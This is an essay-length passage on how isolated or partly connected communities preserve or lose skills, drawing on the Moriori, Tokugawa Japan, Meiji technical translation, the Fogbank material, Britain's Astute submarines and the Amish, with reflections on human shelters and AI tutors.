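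The law lasted for centuries without a written code, in a population the size of a large village. It is easier to pass on than a kayak design, because a child can learn "do not kill" in a sentence, but each generation had to persuade its angry young men to obey. Isolation probably helped, since no outside enemy gave people a reason to abandon the law, but isolation wasn't essential. After 1791, European and Māori sailors from sealing and whaling ships settled among the Moriori, and the islands stayed fairly peaceful for another four decades.

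In November 1835 some members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from Wellington on a European ship, the Rodney, in search of land. The first voyage took three days and the second, with about 430 people aboard, took five. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* gives the dates of both. Moriori outnumbered the newcomers by almost two to one, but their leaders met at Te Awapātiki and reaffirmed Nunuku's Law, and Moriori did not fight.

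The invaders walked across the islands to claim them, as their custom required. In the killings that followed, roughly one Moriori in every five or six died, and the invaders made slaves of everyone else. One Te Ara entry puts the number killed at about 300 and another at "over 200". Disease and demoralisation reduced the population further, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. The survivors were proud that Moriori had not killed a single Māori.

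The law alone does not explain the defeat. The invaders had muskets and recent experience of war, while the Moriori had neither, so resistance might have ended in a worse massacre. But the ban had also removed any reason to practise warfare. The Moriori had given up that skill by choice, and losing it did no harm as long as nobody dangerous could reach the islands.

By 1835, outsiders had technology they had lacked in 1500 and could cross from New Zealand to the Chathams in a few days. This relative loss ended the Moriori's independence even though their own institution was still working. A shelter on Earth would face the same danger if its safety depended on distance or on its neighbours' limited means.

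The Moriori survived as a people. In February 2020, they and the New Zealand government signed a settlement of their historical claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The settlement took legal effect two years later.

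## Tokugawa Japan: what two centuries of restricted contact did

The isolated populations described so far numbered in the thousands at most. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates that Japan had about 17 million people in 1600 and 31 million in 1721. In the 1630s its rulers restricted contact with foreigners to a few supervised gateways, and they kept the restrictions until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan also had printed books, schools and large cities, so it is a better guide than Tasmania to what might happen in a big modern shelter.

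The shoguns of the Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, governing from Edo, now Tokyo. Under them, some 260 lords ran their own domains.

### How closed was Japan?

Japan was more involved with the world in 1599 than ever before, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*. Its traders sailed to ports all along the coast of Asia, Japanese communities had grown up in Southeast Asia, and Japanese armies had spent much of the 1590s trying to conquer Korea. Forty years later most of this had ended. A series of edicts from 1633 to 1639 shut out the Catholic Spanish and Portuguese and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, according to Henry Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*. Those already overseas could not come home. In 1641 the shogunate (the shogun's government) moved the Dutch, the only Europeans it still admitted, to Dejima, an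 artificial island at Nagasaki.

Cullen (2003), in *A History of Japan, 1582–1941*, argues that the shoguns restricted foreign contact because they feared an alliance between foreigners and lords who had grown rich from trade, which could have restarted the civil wars that ended in 1600. The Portuguese were the greater risk because they were numerous, sometimes married locally and had friends among the lords.

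Trade continued through four gateways. Chinese and Dutch merchants came to Nagasaki, which the shogun controlled directly. The lord of Tsushima handled relations with Korea, the lord of Satsuma with the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa), and the lord of Matsumae with the Ainu of Ezo (now Hokkaido).

Historians disagree about whether to call this "national seclusion", the usual translation of the Japanese word *sakoku*. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, rejects the term. Almost all the supposed seclusion edicts were instructions to the governor of Nagasaki, so Arano reads the travel ban as covering only the seas that the governor supervised, towards Southeast Asia. At any time, 500 or more Japanese lived in a trading compound at Busan in Korea, and the shogunate received 12 missions from Korea and 18 from Ryukyu. China and Korea restricted their own people's voyages in similar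 ways, and Arano prefers their shared term, meaning "maritime restrictions".

The word *sakoku* is also much newer than the policy. Engelbert Kaempfer, a German doctor who visited Japan in 1690–92, wrote an essay arguing that the Japanese were wise to keep their country shut. In 1801 Shizuki Tadao, an interpreter at Nagasaki, translated it from Dutch and coined *sakoku* for the title. The idea spread, and by 1856, as the Nippon Foundation notes, an official in charge of coastal defence was writing of "the laws on national seclusion" as if they had been called that since the 1630s.

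Cullen knows this history but keeps the term, because he thinks historians have exaggerated the Korean trade in reaction to older accounts of a blindly repressive policy. Eighteenth-century records mention a handful of Western castaways in 1704 and then, apart from the few ships that called at Nagasaki, Western ships only in 1771, 1778 and 1792. From 1825 to 1842 the shogunate had standing orders to fire on any Western ships that came. Trade volumes support Cullen's view for the later period. Smith reports that foreign trade rose somewhat after the edicts and flourished until about 1700, but the shogunate cut it after 1715 to save silver and copper. Saito (2005), in *Pre-Modern Economic Growth Revisited*, describes foreign trade as negligible by the eighteenth century.

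Arano is right that Japan was never sealed. But the survival of skills depends most on how many people could learn from foreigners, and very few could. The Japanese at Busan were envoys and merchants from a single domain. After 1700 only about 20 people lived on Dejima, including the servants the Dutch brought with them. Japan was a selectively connected shelter with very few contacts, which its government chose.

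### Learning from Dutch books

Mostly goods and books came through the opening. At first the shogunate banned even Chinese translations of Western books, because Jesuit missionaries had written many of them. The shogun Yoshimune lifted the ban in 1720 (Smith gives 1721) for books that did not discuss Christianity. The interpreters at Nagasaki had been privately translating Dutch medical and technical texts since the 1650s, and their knowledge gradually reached doctors and astronomers in Edo.

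The most famous result was a translation of a Dutch anatomy book. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku took the book to the dissection of an executed criminal and found that the organs matched its plates, while the Chinese diagrams they had studied were wrong. They knew little Dutch and had no Dutch anatomist to ask, but they worked out a translation with a few colleagues and published it in 1774. Being able to check what they read against a body gave them a great advantage over someone trying to learn a craft from a book.

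Machines were harder to adopt. Sasaki's *Endogenous technology and society in Japan* (1981) describes repeated attempts to replace the buckets used to drain the silver mine on Sado island. The mine tried a scoop wheel in 1653 and returned to the idea in 1790. In 1782 an official introduced a hand pump based on a Dutch one, and a trial calculation put the saving at 1,144 gold coins a year. But a local account from 1840 still recommended buckets, because the devices often broke down and could not keep up with the water. Few people there could repair them, and labour was cheap because the mine treated its workers like slaves and used prisoners when it ran short. Sheltered humans who adopt a new machine from outside may also need to let in someone who can repair it.

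The shogunate also wanted to know what foreigners were doing. From 1644 it required arriving Dutch ships to report on events abroad, and in 1811 it set up an office to translate Western books. These sources gave officials what Cullen calls a practical but incomplete understanding of the West.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The Portuguese brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths, who already made excellent steel for swords, were producing guns within a year. In 1556 a merchant told a Portuguese traveller that the country had 300,000 guns. That figure is hearsay, but guns had certainly become common enough to change how armies fought.

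In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and returned to the sword for more than two centuries. He hoped that a world trying to control nuclear weapons would take Japan as a model. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called the story "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Enomoto, writing about Japanese gun control, reports that Japanese historians have severely criticised or dismissed Perrin's argument, but that most English-language accounts still draw heavily on his book.

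Guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that ate their crops. Officials regulated who could own one, and for much of the period people thought of guns as farm tools. In the 1840s, as villagers began to worry about masterless samurai and other strangers, they came to see guns as weapons again.

The shogunate's own rules also suggest that it wanted to control guns rather than abolish them. In 1607, thirty years before Perrin's turning point, it forbade the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, one of the main centres, to move to other provinces. It ordered village officers to keep the gunpowder recipe secret, and in return exempted the makers from various taxes. Much later, a Kunitomo gunsmith named Tōbei wrote a manual meant to let any country blacksmith make a gun.

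So the Japanese kept the ability to make guns. Kunitomo, with about 40 gunsmiths, is a small puzzle for Henrich's model. If they had learned only from one another, the hardest skill they could have sustained would have had an *α*/*β* of about 4.3, far below the 7.3 for the Tasmanians. They probably kept the skill because the learners also included gunsmiths in other towns, and because they did the work for a living and had old guns to copy.

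Japanese guns fell behind in relative terms, since most stayed much the same while European gunmakers moved from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to percussion locks. Japan's soldiers lost more. There was no war from the 1630s to the 1850s, and the samurai became officials. Tamaki (2014) writes in *Japanese Economic Growth during the Edo Period* that they "forgot how to fight".

Perrin also concluded that a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how the story of the guns proved this. Perrin's premise is also wrong, because the Tokugawa economy grew.

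### Ships and other losses

Building ocean-going ships is a better example of a lost ability. In the early seventeenth century, merchants with a permit from the shogun sailed regularly to Southeast Asia. The shogunate ended these voyages in the 1630s and banned the building of large ships. Shipyards turned to smaller boats for the coastal trade, which by Cullen's estimate probably became the largest in the world.

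Boatbuilding as a whole therefore did well, and Japan lost only ocean-going ships and the navigation they needed. The loss began as policy, since many people in 1640 could still have built and sailed such ships. By 1800 hardly anyone can have had experience of either. Something similar may have happened to fishing in Tasmania if people first gave it up by choice. Nobody could openly try to build a large ship while the ban lasted, so no failed attempt shows when the ability disappeared. But unlike the Moriori, the Japanese still had timber and thousands of skilled carpenters, and the knowledge they were missing was in use abroad.

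Sasaki describes two smaller losses with different causes. In the 1620s and 1630s the Sado mine extracted silver using mercury. When Japan's own mercury ran short, trade restrictions kept the mine from importing more, and it had to give up the method. Printers also largely stopped using movable type, which had come from Korea, and went back to carved wooden blocks. Sasaki attributes this to type being unsuited to printing large numbers of copies. If so, printers dropped it because wooden blocks suited their purpose better, not because of isolation.

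### What grew

Farming is the clearest case of improvement. Saito reports that between 1721 and 1872 farmland expanded by only 6 percent and population by 10 percent, while farm output rose by 46 percent, or about a third per person. Farmers achieved this increase mainly with more fertiliser, more careful work and more crops from each field. From the late seventeenth century they could also read farming manuals. One from the early 1680s explained which hoe suited which soil and compared devices for raising water. Another, which Miyazaki Yasusada published in 1697, drew on a Chinese work from 1639 and circulated widely in print.

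The domains could have prevented such methods from spreading. If each lord had guarded his best techniques, Japan would have been some 260 small populations instead of one large one. The economists Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky argued that this did happen in farming, and that the best existing methods spread across the country only after 1868. *Technological Diffusion in Agriculture Under the Bakuhan System* (1971) argues instead that lords who needed money had good reason to acquire better methods, and that in the most advanced region, around Kyoto and Osaka, the lords' lands were too fragmented and intermingled for barriers to work. New methods did spread slowly, as they did everywhere before railways. In England on the eve of the industrial revolution, an innovation travelled no more than a mile a year.

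Crafts spread when people moved. The silk weavers of Nishijin, in Kyoto, had the best looms in the country. In 1738 two of them accepted an invitation to Kiryu, a weaving district north-west of Edo, and showed local weavers how to build and use the tall loom, which made patterned cloth. Within three years Kiryu had 40 tall looms. Its weavers were soon selling patterned gauze in Kyoto, and in 1745 the alarmed Nishijin weavers got the shogunate's approval for a guild to protect their trade. Kiryu's weavers later improved the technology they had borrowed, and in 1783 a local inventor used a waterwheel to drive a machine that twisted yarn. Similarly, a potter's son from Seto spent several years in Kyushu learning to make porcelain before he could produce it at home. These learners needed long contact with experts, as the Polar Inuit did when migrants brought back the kayak, but they could find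 the experts inside Japan.

The restrictions even encouraged some new skills. As the silver mines ran out, Japan could no longer pay for Chinese silk, sugar, cotton and ginseng. Yoshimune promoted ginseng-growing, and Tamaki reports that by the end of the eighteenth century the country was producing all of these goods itself. The Japanese learned to make them because imports were becoming unaffordable, whereas people in a supplied shelter may forget how to make whatever arrives from outside. The Japanese also had help that a shelter might lack, including foreign plants and books. Much of the sugar came from Ryukyu and the Amami Islands, and the herring that fertilised Japanese fields came from Ezo. Arano acknowledges that Japan exploited the people of all three places.

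Education spread without much direction from the government. Families paid to send their children to small private schools, where the children learned to read, write and calculate. Tamaki describes literacy as high even among women. Cullen writes that the state imposed no orthodoxy in belief or teaching, so schools competed and people could study Western science.

Towns grew less evenly. The share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 doubled between 1600 and 1721, and Edo reached about a million inhabitants. Later, most of the lords' castle towns lost population, and Osaka shrank by nearly 20 percent. Industry and trade were moving to smaller places in the countryside, where labour was cheaper, so these losses need not indicate a wider decline.

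### Falling behind Britain

For much of the twentieth century, Japanese historians dismissed the Tokugawa period as one of stagnation. Tamaki attributes this to the influence of Marxism and to Japan's defeat in the Second World War, which made the country's past look backward. Historians began to revise this view in the 1970s. In 1973 Thomas Smith argued that Japan, like western Europe, had a modest but lasting rise in output per person before it industrialised. Ten years later Susan Hanley went further, claiming that Japanese living standards had matched Western ones until the nineteenth century.

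Later figures support Thomas Smith more than Hanley. Saito estimates that real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by about 0.10 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, or nearly a fifth in total. Output per person grew at about the same rate. In north-western Europe, output grew twice as fast between 1500 and 1750, but real wages fell by about 10 percent. Saito links this to widening inequality in Europe, which Japan largely avoided. Japan therefore compares better with north-western Europe on labourers' wages than on output per person, an average that includes London merchants.

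Bassino and colleagues estimate output from records of land, harvests, wages and town sizes. They express it in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

| Year | Japan's population (millions) | Share in towns of 10,000 or more | Output per person, Japan | Output per person, Britain | Japan as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 17.0 | 6.4% | $667 | $1,077 | 62% |
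| 1721 | 31.3 | 12.6% | $675 | $1,605 | 42% |
| 1804 | 30.7 | 12.8% | $828 | $2,080 | 40% |
| 1846 | 32.2 | 12.3% | $903 | $2,997 | 30% |

Japan's output per person was 35 percent higher in 1846 than in 1600. Each figure could be off by about 10 percent either way, but there would still be some growth even if the 1600 figure were too low and the 1846 figure too high. Nearly all of the growth in output per person came after 1721. Before then, total output grew fast, but so did the population. Life was still hard for some people in the later period, and the famines of the 1780s and 1830s hit the north-east especially hard.

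Over the same years British output per person nearly tripled. Isolation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because countries in the same data that never closed themselves off also lost ground to Britain. Between 1600 and 1850, output per person rose by 31 percent in both the Netherlands and Spain and by only 7 percent in Italy, and it fell in India. Japan was also well behind Britain before the edicts.

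Isolation probably did harm Japan. Saito calls the policy a serious constraint, because growing foreign trade had supported cities and new professions in Europe. Cullen doubts that Japan missed much trade in the seventeenth century, when foreigners wanted little from it besides silver and copper. The greater harm may have come later, from being cut off from new knowledge. As Bassino and colleagues note, Britain's industrial revolution spread fairly quickly to other rich parts of Europe, whose manufacturers could visit British factories or hire British mechanics. The Japanese could do neither, and although their output per person rose between 1804 and 1846, it fell from 40 to 30 percent of Britain's. The same restrictions did more harm as the outside world changed faster, and people sheltered from an AI-run frontier would have to expect much faster change outside.

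### Japan in 1853

By 1853, Japan had lost few abilities outright. Its people were better at farming, weaving and many other trades than their ancestors had been in the 1630s. The most important abilities they had lost were sailing the open ocean and fighting a war, and both mattered a great deal when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships that year.

Population size explains part of the contrast with small islands. In a country of 30 million, a craft that only one person in 10,000 practised still had 3,000 practitioners, nearly four times Henrich's estimate for a typical Tasmanian craft. People could also learn from others far away. The shogunate required the lords to spend alternate years in Edo, and they travelled with retinues of hundreds along roads that improved as a result. Smith credits this traffic with carrying new knowledge to even the most remote castle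 towns. Printed manuals reached people who never met an expert, and Chinese and Dutch books supplied ideas that nobody in Japan had thought of. Japan had all these advantages at once, so its history can't show whether 30 million people would have done as well without books or foreign contact, and it is even weaker evidence about a settlement of 100,000.

The relative loss was large, and understanding it was not enough to make up for it. Decades of Dutch reports and translations had taught Japanese officials enough to recognise that they would lose a war. Cullen thinks this realism helped them keep their concessions small in 1853 and 1854 and prolong the later negotiations while the country began to catch up. But Japan could no longer choose how much contact to have. In the 1630s the European powers had been weak in Asia and at war with one another, and for most of the next century they were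 busy further south. By the 1850s they were cooperating, and their fleets were already in the north Pacific. In 1858 Japan signed treaties that opened its ports to trade and exempted foreign residents from the jurisdiction of its courts.

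## Written records: Japan's catch-up and a lost American material

The Tasmanians and the Polar Inuit had no writing, so once the last person who knew a skill had died, nobody could look it up. People in a shelter would have libraries, but how much those protect them depends on how much of a skill its practitioners can write down.

Economists call knowledge recorded in manuals, textbooks and drawings codified knowledge. It can reach people who never meet the author. Tacit knowledge is the know-how missing from written instructions, which people learn by practising with experts. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) gives the example of a master spinner demonstrating a spinning machine. The spinner can't write down every hand movement because they don't notice some of them.

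The historical evidence seems mixed. Japan industrialised in the late nineteenth century with the help of hundreds of translated manuals. Around 2000, the United States tried to remake a material that its own factory had produced in the 1980s, but failed at first.

### Japan learns to read about machines

Perry returned to Japan in 1854 with a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras. These machines showed the Japanese how far they had fallen behind, but not how to build a locomotive.

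Some lords had already turned to books. In 1850 the domain of Saga, in Kyushu, built a furnace for casting iron guns by following a Dutch work on the foundry at Liège, with no foreign founder to ask. The first castings failed, and the team made usable guns only after many attempts. The team included translators, an experienced metal caster and a swordsmith, so the book added to skills they already had.

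Cotton spinning took longer. The lord of Satsuma showed an adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book that turned out to be about spinning machinery. Ishikawa read Dutch but not English, and Japan had no adequate English dictionary, so he sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. Japan's first cotton mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired Ishikawa. Even then, British engineers came to set up the machines.

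Japanese had no words for most of the things in these books, which was a more basic problem for translators than grammar. If translators had each invented their own terms, readers would have met several names for the same part. The shogunate had set up an Institute of Barbarian Books soon after Perry's arrival, and its staff built new terms from Chinese characters that every educated reader knew. In 1866 Fukuzawa Yukichi, a government translator, named the telegraph *denshin*, or "electric message". The institute printed only 200 copies of its first English dictionary in 1862, but a much larger run followed in 1866, and a dictionary with two to three times as many words appeared in 1871. Juhász and colleagues found that the number of words entering Japanese each year stayed at about 100 in the decade after Perry, rose to around 500 with the first dictionary and passed 1,000 after the larger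 one.

In the three and a half centuries before 1860, the Japanese translated eight Western technical books. By 1900 they had translated 608. The state paid for much of this work, and about three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify from 1870 to 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could paraphrase.

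### Did the books make the difference?

Many countries opened to trade in the nineteenth century and built railways and banks, but few outside Europe and North America industrialised. Juhász and colleagues think one reason is that most people had almost nothing technical to read. They searched library catalogues for books on industry, farming, commerce and applied science in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japan was no better placed than other poor countries at that point, but between 1880 and 1890 its national library's stock of Japanese technical books grew from 706 to 2,823. Among European languages, only English and French had more than that in 1870.

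The timing fits Japan's exports. In 1883, a quarter century after the country opened to trade, about 80 percent of its exports were still raw silk, tea and other primary products. By 1896, manufactured goods made up around 60 percent.

Two things that rise together need not be cause and effect, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. If written knowledge was what Japan had lacked, the industries with most to learn from British inventions should have gained most once people could read about them. To measure this, the researchers collected 460 English-language technical manuals, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, and summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, and calculated

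$$\text{relevance of British patents to industry } i=\frac{B\cdot M_i}{\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert M_i\rVert}$$

Here *B* is the list for the patents and $M_i$ is the list for the industry's manuals. The score is 0 if the two lists share no words and 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, because its manuals and the patents both mention spindles and rollers often. Charcoal, spices and lead scored below 0.01. Since the score uses only English texts, it can't be distorted by Japanese translators choosing books for industries that were already doing well.

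Among 71 Japanese industries, those that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth about 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 19 points. Their productivity, which the researchers inferred from trade patterns, grew about 1.2 points a year faster.

Other countries had the same inventions to learn from. In places that spoke none of the four main technical languages, the same difference in score went with export growth about 7 points a year slower. In places that spoke one of them, the coefficients imply growth a little under 1 point faster. So while Japan was catching up, countries with few technical books were losing ground relative to other countries in the industries that Britain had transformed.

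Japan had been falling behind in those industries too. From 1875 to 1880, its exports grew more slowly where British patents were most relevant. The pattern reversed around 1890, and by 1895 exports were clearly growing faster in those industries. That was 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration replaced the shogunate in 1868. If free trade or the new government's early reforms had been enough, the change should have come sooner.

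This is good evidence that Japan's industries grew by absorbing foreign technical knowledge, but weaker evidence that they absorbed it from books. The score measures what an industry could learn from British inventions, and a cotton mill could also learn by hiring an engineer. Juhász and colleagues answer that most of the reforms, including the peak in hiring foreigners, were over by 1875. But schools and colleges take years to affect a workforce. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, while the books were accumulating and people who had studied under the foreigners were starting careers. The score treats all these routes alike, so it can't separate their effects. It also explains only about a tenth of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

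Juhász and colleagues call written knowledge necessary but not sufficient. China went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian, yet its people were hardly richer in 1961 than in 1950. The researchers blame the political disasters of the period, the Great Leap Forward and then the Cultural Revolution.

### "Live machines"

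A purchasing agent for the shogunate had advised his superiors to bring home a live machine, meaning an instructor, as well as "a dead machine." The Japanese government eventually hired 2,400 foreigners, who worked a total of 9,506 years, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to schools and colleges or to the ministries building railways, telegraphs and waterworks. In 1876 their pay was about 2 percent of all government spending. The government also sent people abroad to see factories for themselves, including a mission of about a hundred officials and students that left in 1871 and was away for two years.

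The Japanese combined books with practice. At the Imperial College of Engineering, run by a young Scottish engineer named Henry Dyer, students read standard British manuals in English and spent long periods working in mines and firms. Large cotton mills set up their own schools, where male workers studied translated catalogues from the British machine-maker Platt Brothers. Juhász and colleagues cite a study of cotton mills in the 1890s, which found that mills with at least one college-trained engineer had more spindles, higher productivity and better returns. But better-run mills may have been more likely to hire an engineer, so the engineers may not account for all of the difference.

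Japan had hardly any modern textile mills in 1870. By 1910 its mills produced 96 to 98 percent as much per unit of capital as British mills. Catching up took one working lifetime and a great deal of money, which a land tax introduced in 1873 helped to raise. By 1884 Japan was raising eight times as much tax per person as China.

A shelter that decided to rejoin the outside world might struggle to copy Japan's catch-up, because Japanese people were learning from industries that were still running. A spinner who got stuck in 1885 could ask someone who had run the same machine in Lancashire.

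### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A factory at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the government decided to stop production and dismantle the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of one type and found that it needed more Fogbank, which nobody was still making.

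GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the agency had kept few records of how the material was made and that almost everyone who knew how to produce it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The agency had lost the ability to produce Fogbank in about ten years, much less than a working life. In Henrich's model, a skill fades over generations as people copy it imperfectly, but here people had stopped practicing it.

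NNSA knew this was one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to consider a substitute. It carried out none of the three properly. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and an argument over safety rules. The agency temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

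In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort at the laboratories and factories did not solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready in the meantime.

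In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost "the recipe" and described the trouble as normal when anyone starts making a complex material in a new factory. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff made the work harder. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the agency may well have had the recipe but been unable for a time to make the material from it.

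Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories involved, later explained why. The original process had worked partly because of something nobody had recognised, so nobody had recorded, tested or controlled it. Staff at the new factory unknowingly changed it, which made the product worse. Once investigators understood the cause, they made it an explicit step and monitored it.

Better record-keeping alone would not have prevented this, because the original workers could not write down what they did not know. Even a long conversation with a retired expert might not have revealed it. Continuous production would have preserved the step by accident, as long as nobody altered it.

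The records in this case were poor, though, so it is weak evidence of what good records could do. Staff at Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant, documented every process in detail, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory still uses their files to make decisions about current production. Management also deserves much of the blame. GAO notes that the year's delay in opening the Fogbank factory matches the year's delay in the programme almost exactly. The loss was temporary, too, as the agency was producing usable material by the spring of 2008. The $69 million was about 2 percent of what it then expected the whole warhead programme to cost. But the agency could call on several national laboratories and hire outside companies, which a settlement of a few thousand people could not do.

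### Britain's submarines

Britain had a similar problem with nuclear submarines. In 1997 its Ministry of Defence ordered the first three of the Astute class from a company whose shipyard, at Barrow in north-west England, had built most of the country's earlier ones. But nobody in Britain had designed a new class for almost twenty years. The end of the Cold War had delayed the next one, and employment at the yard had dropped from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Those who stayed had worked on simpler surface ships.

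According to a 2011 study for the ministry by RAND, an American research institute, Barrow had lost the years of experience its craftsmen once used to decide how to build from drawings that contained little detail. A complete archive of those drawings would therefore have been a poor guide for anyone without that experience. New design software produced detailed instructions, but the remaining workers weren't used to following them, which caused more confusion. Many suppliers had also left the business, so the yard could no longer buy parts that its plans required.

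Barrow had fallen behind as well. Its workers still installed pipes in lengths of no more than two metres, the most one person could carry down into a hull, and each join needed a weld. American yards, which had kept building while the British paused, had learned to fit out large sections of a submarine before putting them together.

The ministry also lost some of its ability to judge the work. It had kept 50 people at the yard during the previous programme but now kept four, because it believed the contractor should manage its own risks. The extent of the trouble became clear only in 2002, when the project was already more than three years late.

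In 2003 the ministry asked for American help. About a hundred designers and managers from Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy, worked on the project. Roughly a dozen were at Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, drew detailed plans and taught the yard's workers their way of building in sections. One of them later became the project's director. Progress improved, but by 2009 the first submarine was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over its original price.

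RAND doesn't say how much of this came from lost skills, and several causes were unrelated to them. The ministry had accepted an unrealistically low price, the lead company had never designed a submarine, and its designers worked hundreds of kilometres from the yard. Britain also still had some of the relevant knowledge at a dockyard in Plymouth, which had gone on refuelling and repairing nuclear submarines throughout, but the Astute team did not involve the dockyard's experienced staff in testing the new boat.

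### When a manual is enough

The cases suggest that written records work best when the reader can reach someone who still practises the skill. Japanese mill owners could hire such people, and so could the British. The Americans making Fogbank could not, and had to recover the missing knowledge by experiment. They succeeded because they had plenty of money and had kept up related skills. The gunmakers of Saga also worked mostly without outside help, but they knew how to handle molten metal, and a gun that bursts in testing is clearly faulty. Readers can't correct their mistakes so easily when a failure takes decades to show, as with a badly designed dam.

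Continuous practice is the safest way to keep a skill. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) warns that skills in designing, building and testing submarines waste away unless people deliberately preserve them. RAND concludes only that a country should count the cost of restarting before it stops building. A shelter would have to make the same calculation for many more trades. If a settlement with 50,000 workers kept ten people in practice in each of 1,000 trades it didn't currently need, that would take a fifth of its workforce. It would take fewer people to keep general skills such as machining, chemistry and metalwork in constant use, and to rely on records for the rarer trades that people could rebuild from them.

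A skill that drops out of use in a sealed or supplied shelter is in the same position as Fogbank, because no practitioner is within reach. A selectively connected community could seek outside help, as Japan and Britain did, but only if somebody outside still does the work. On an AI-run frontier, that might be an AI system with methods no human has ever used. Electric Boat could teach Barrow because both relied on human workers, and Electric Boat's had faced many of the same difficulties.

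### What textbooks and AI tutors would change

The starter set of textbooks that kh proposes could be much better than anything the Japanese had. Its writers could explain every term and add films of experts at work, which would capture some of the hand movements that a master spinner can't describe. But a manual also depends on supplies. Barrow's plans depended on suppliers who no longer existed, and a textbook on making anaesthetics is little use to people who can't obtain the ingredients. The textbooks would have to cover the whole chain of trades, down to materials that settlers could dig up or grow.

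Planners of a shelter could also test the textbook for each important trade before the experts leave, by giving it to novices with no other help and correcting it wherever they fail. If NNSA's predecessors had asked a second team to make Fogbank from the written instructions while the first team still had its jobs, the test might have revealed the hidden step.

AI tutors could do more. A tutor that watches a learner's hands and answers questions would do much of what Japan paid 2,400 foreigners to do. It would not retire, and it could teach every generation equally well. In Henrich's model, a tutor that always held to the original standard would keep copying errors from building up, so even a small settlement might sustain a difficult craft. No community has relied on such a tutor for generations, so this is a prediction from the model, and it assumes that the tutor's knowledge is complete.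 A tutor trained only on Fogbank's records would have missed the same step the engineers did, unless it could also run experiments and work out what was wrong.

A tutor also wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to practise. If nobody needs a submarine or a bone tool, lessons can keep a few people interested, but they won't produce a shipyard full of experienced workers. The tutors would need repair, and if only the frontier can make their parts, they are one more thing it has to supply. If a hundred crafts depend on the same machines, teaching in all of them could stop at once, whereas a hundred human experts are unlikely to die in the same year.

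A settlement could reduce that danger by using AI tutors as Japan used its foreign instructors, mostly to train their replacements. The tutors might teach the first generation or two and leave on a fixed date. For a few years before that date, residents could run each trade without them to find out what they still couldn't do. Temporary tutors would also be easier to reconcile with kh's ban, because an AI able to teach every human trade would come close to the general intelligence that the settlers had moved to another galaxy to avoid.

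## The Amish: living by choice beside an advancing economy

The Amish of North America have spent more than a century choosing which of their neighbours' inventions to use, which makes them the best living example of a selectively connected community. They are a Christian group that began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s and came to Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. They drive horse-drawn buggies, dress plainly and speak a German dialect at home. They also readily buy some modern goods, though many outsiders think they reject technology altogether. *Technology* (2013), by Elizabethtown College's Young Center, a research institute in Pennsylvania, lists gas grills, shop tools and camping equipment among these goods.

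### How a district decides

The Amish have no national authority. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own *Ordnung*, agreed rules on matters such as dress and technology that members almost never write down. According to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), members review the rules twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a vote on something new or allow it by ignoring it.

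The Amish make most of their decisions between these meetings. Kevin Kelly, who blogs about technology at The Technium, says they start by refusing anything new, whereas most people start by accepting it. Still, somebody often tries a new device. A rule against telephones in the home may not say how far away one must be, so one family puts a phone at the end of the lane and another puts one in the workshop. After some months or years, the church may accept the arrangement or ask the family to give it up. Members also consider what neighbouring districts think.

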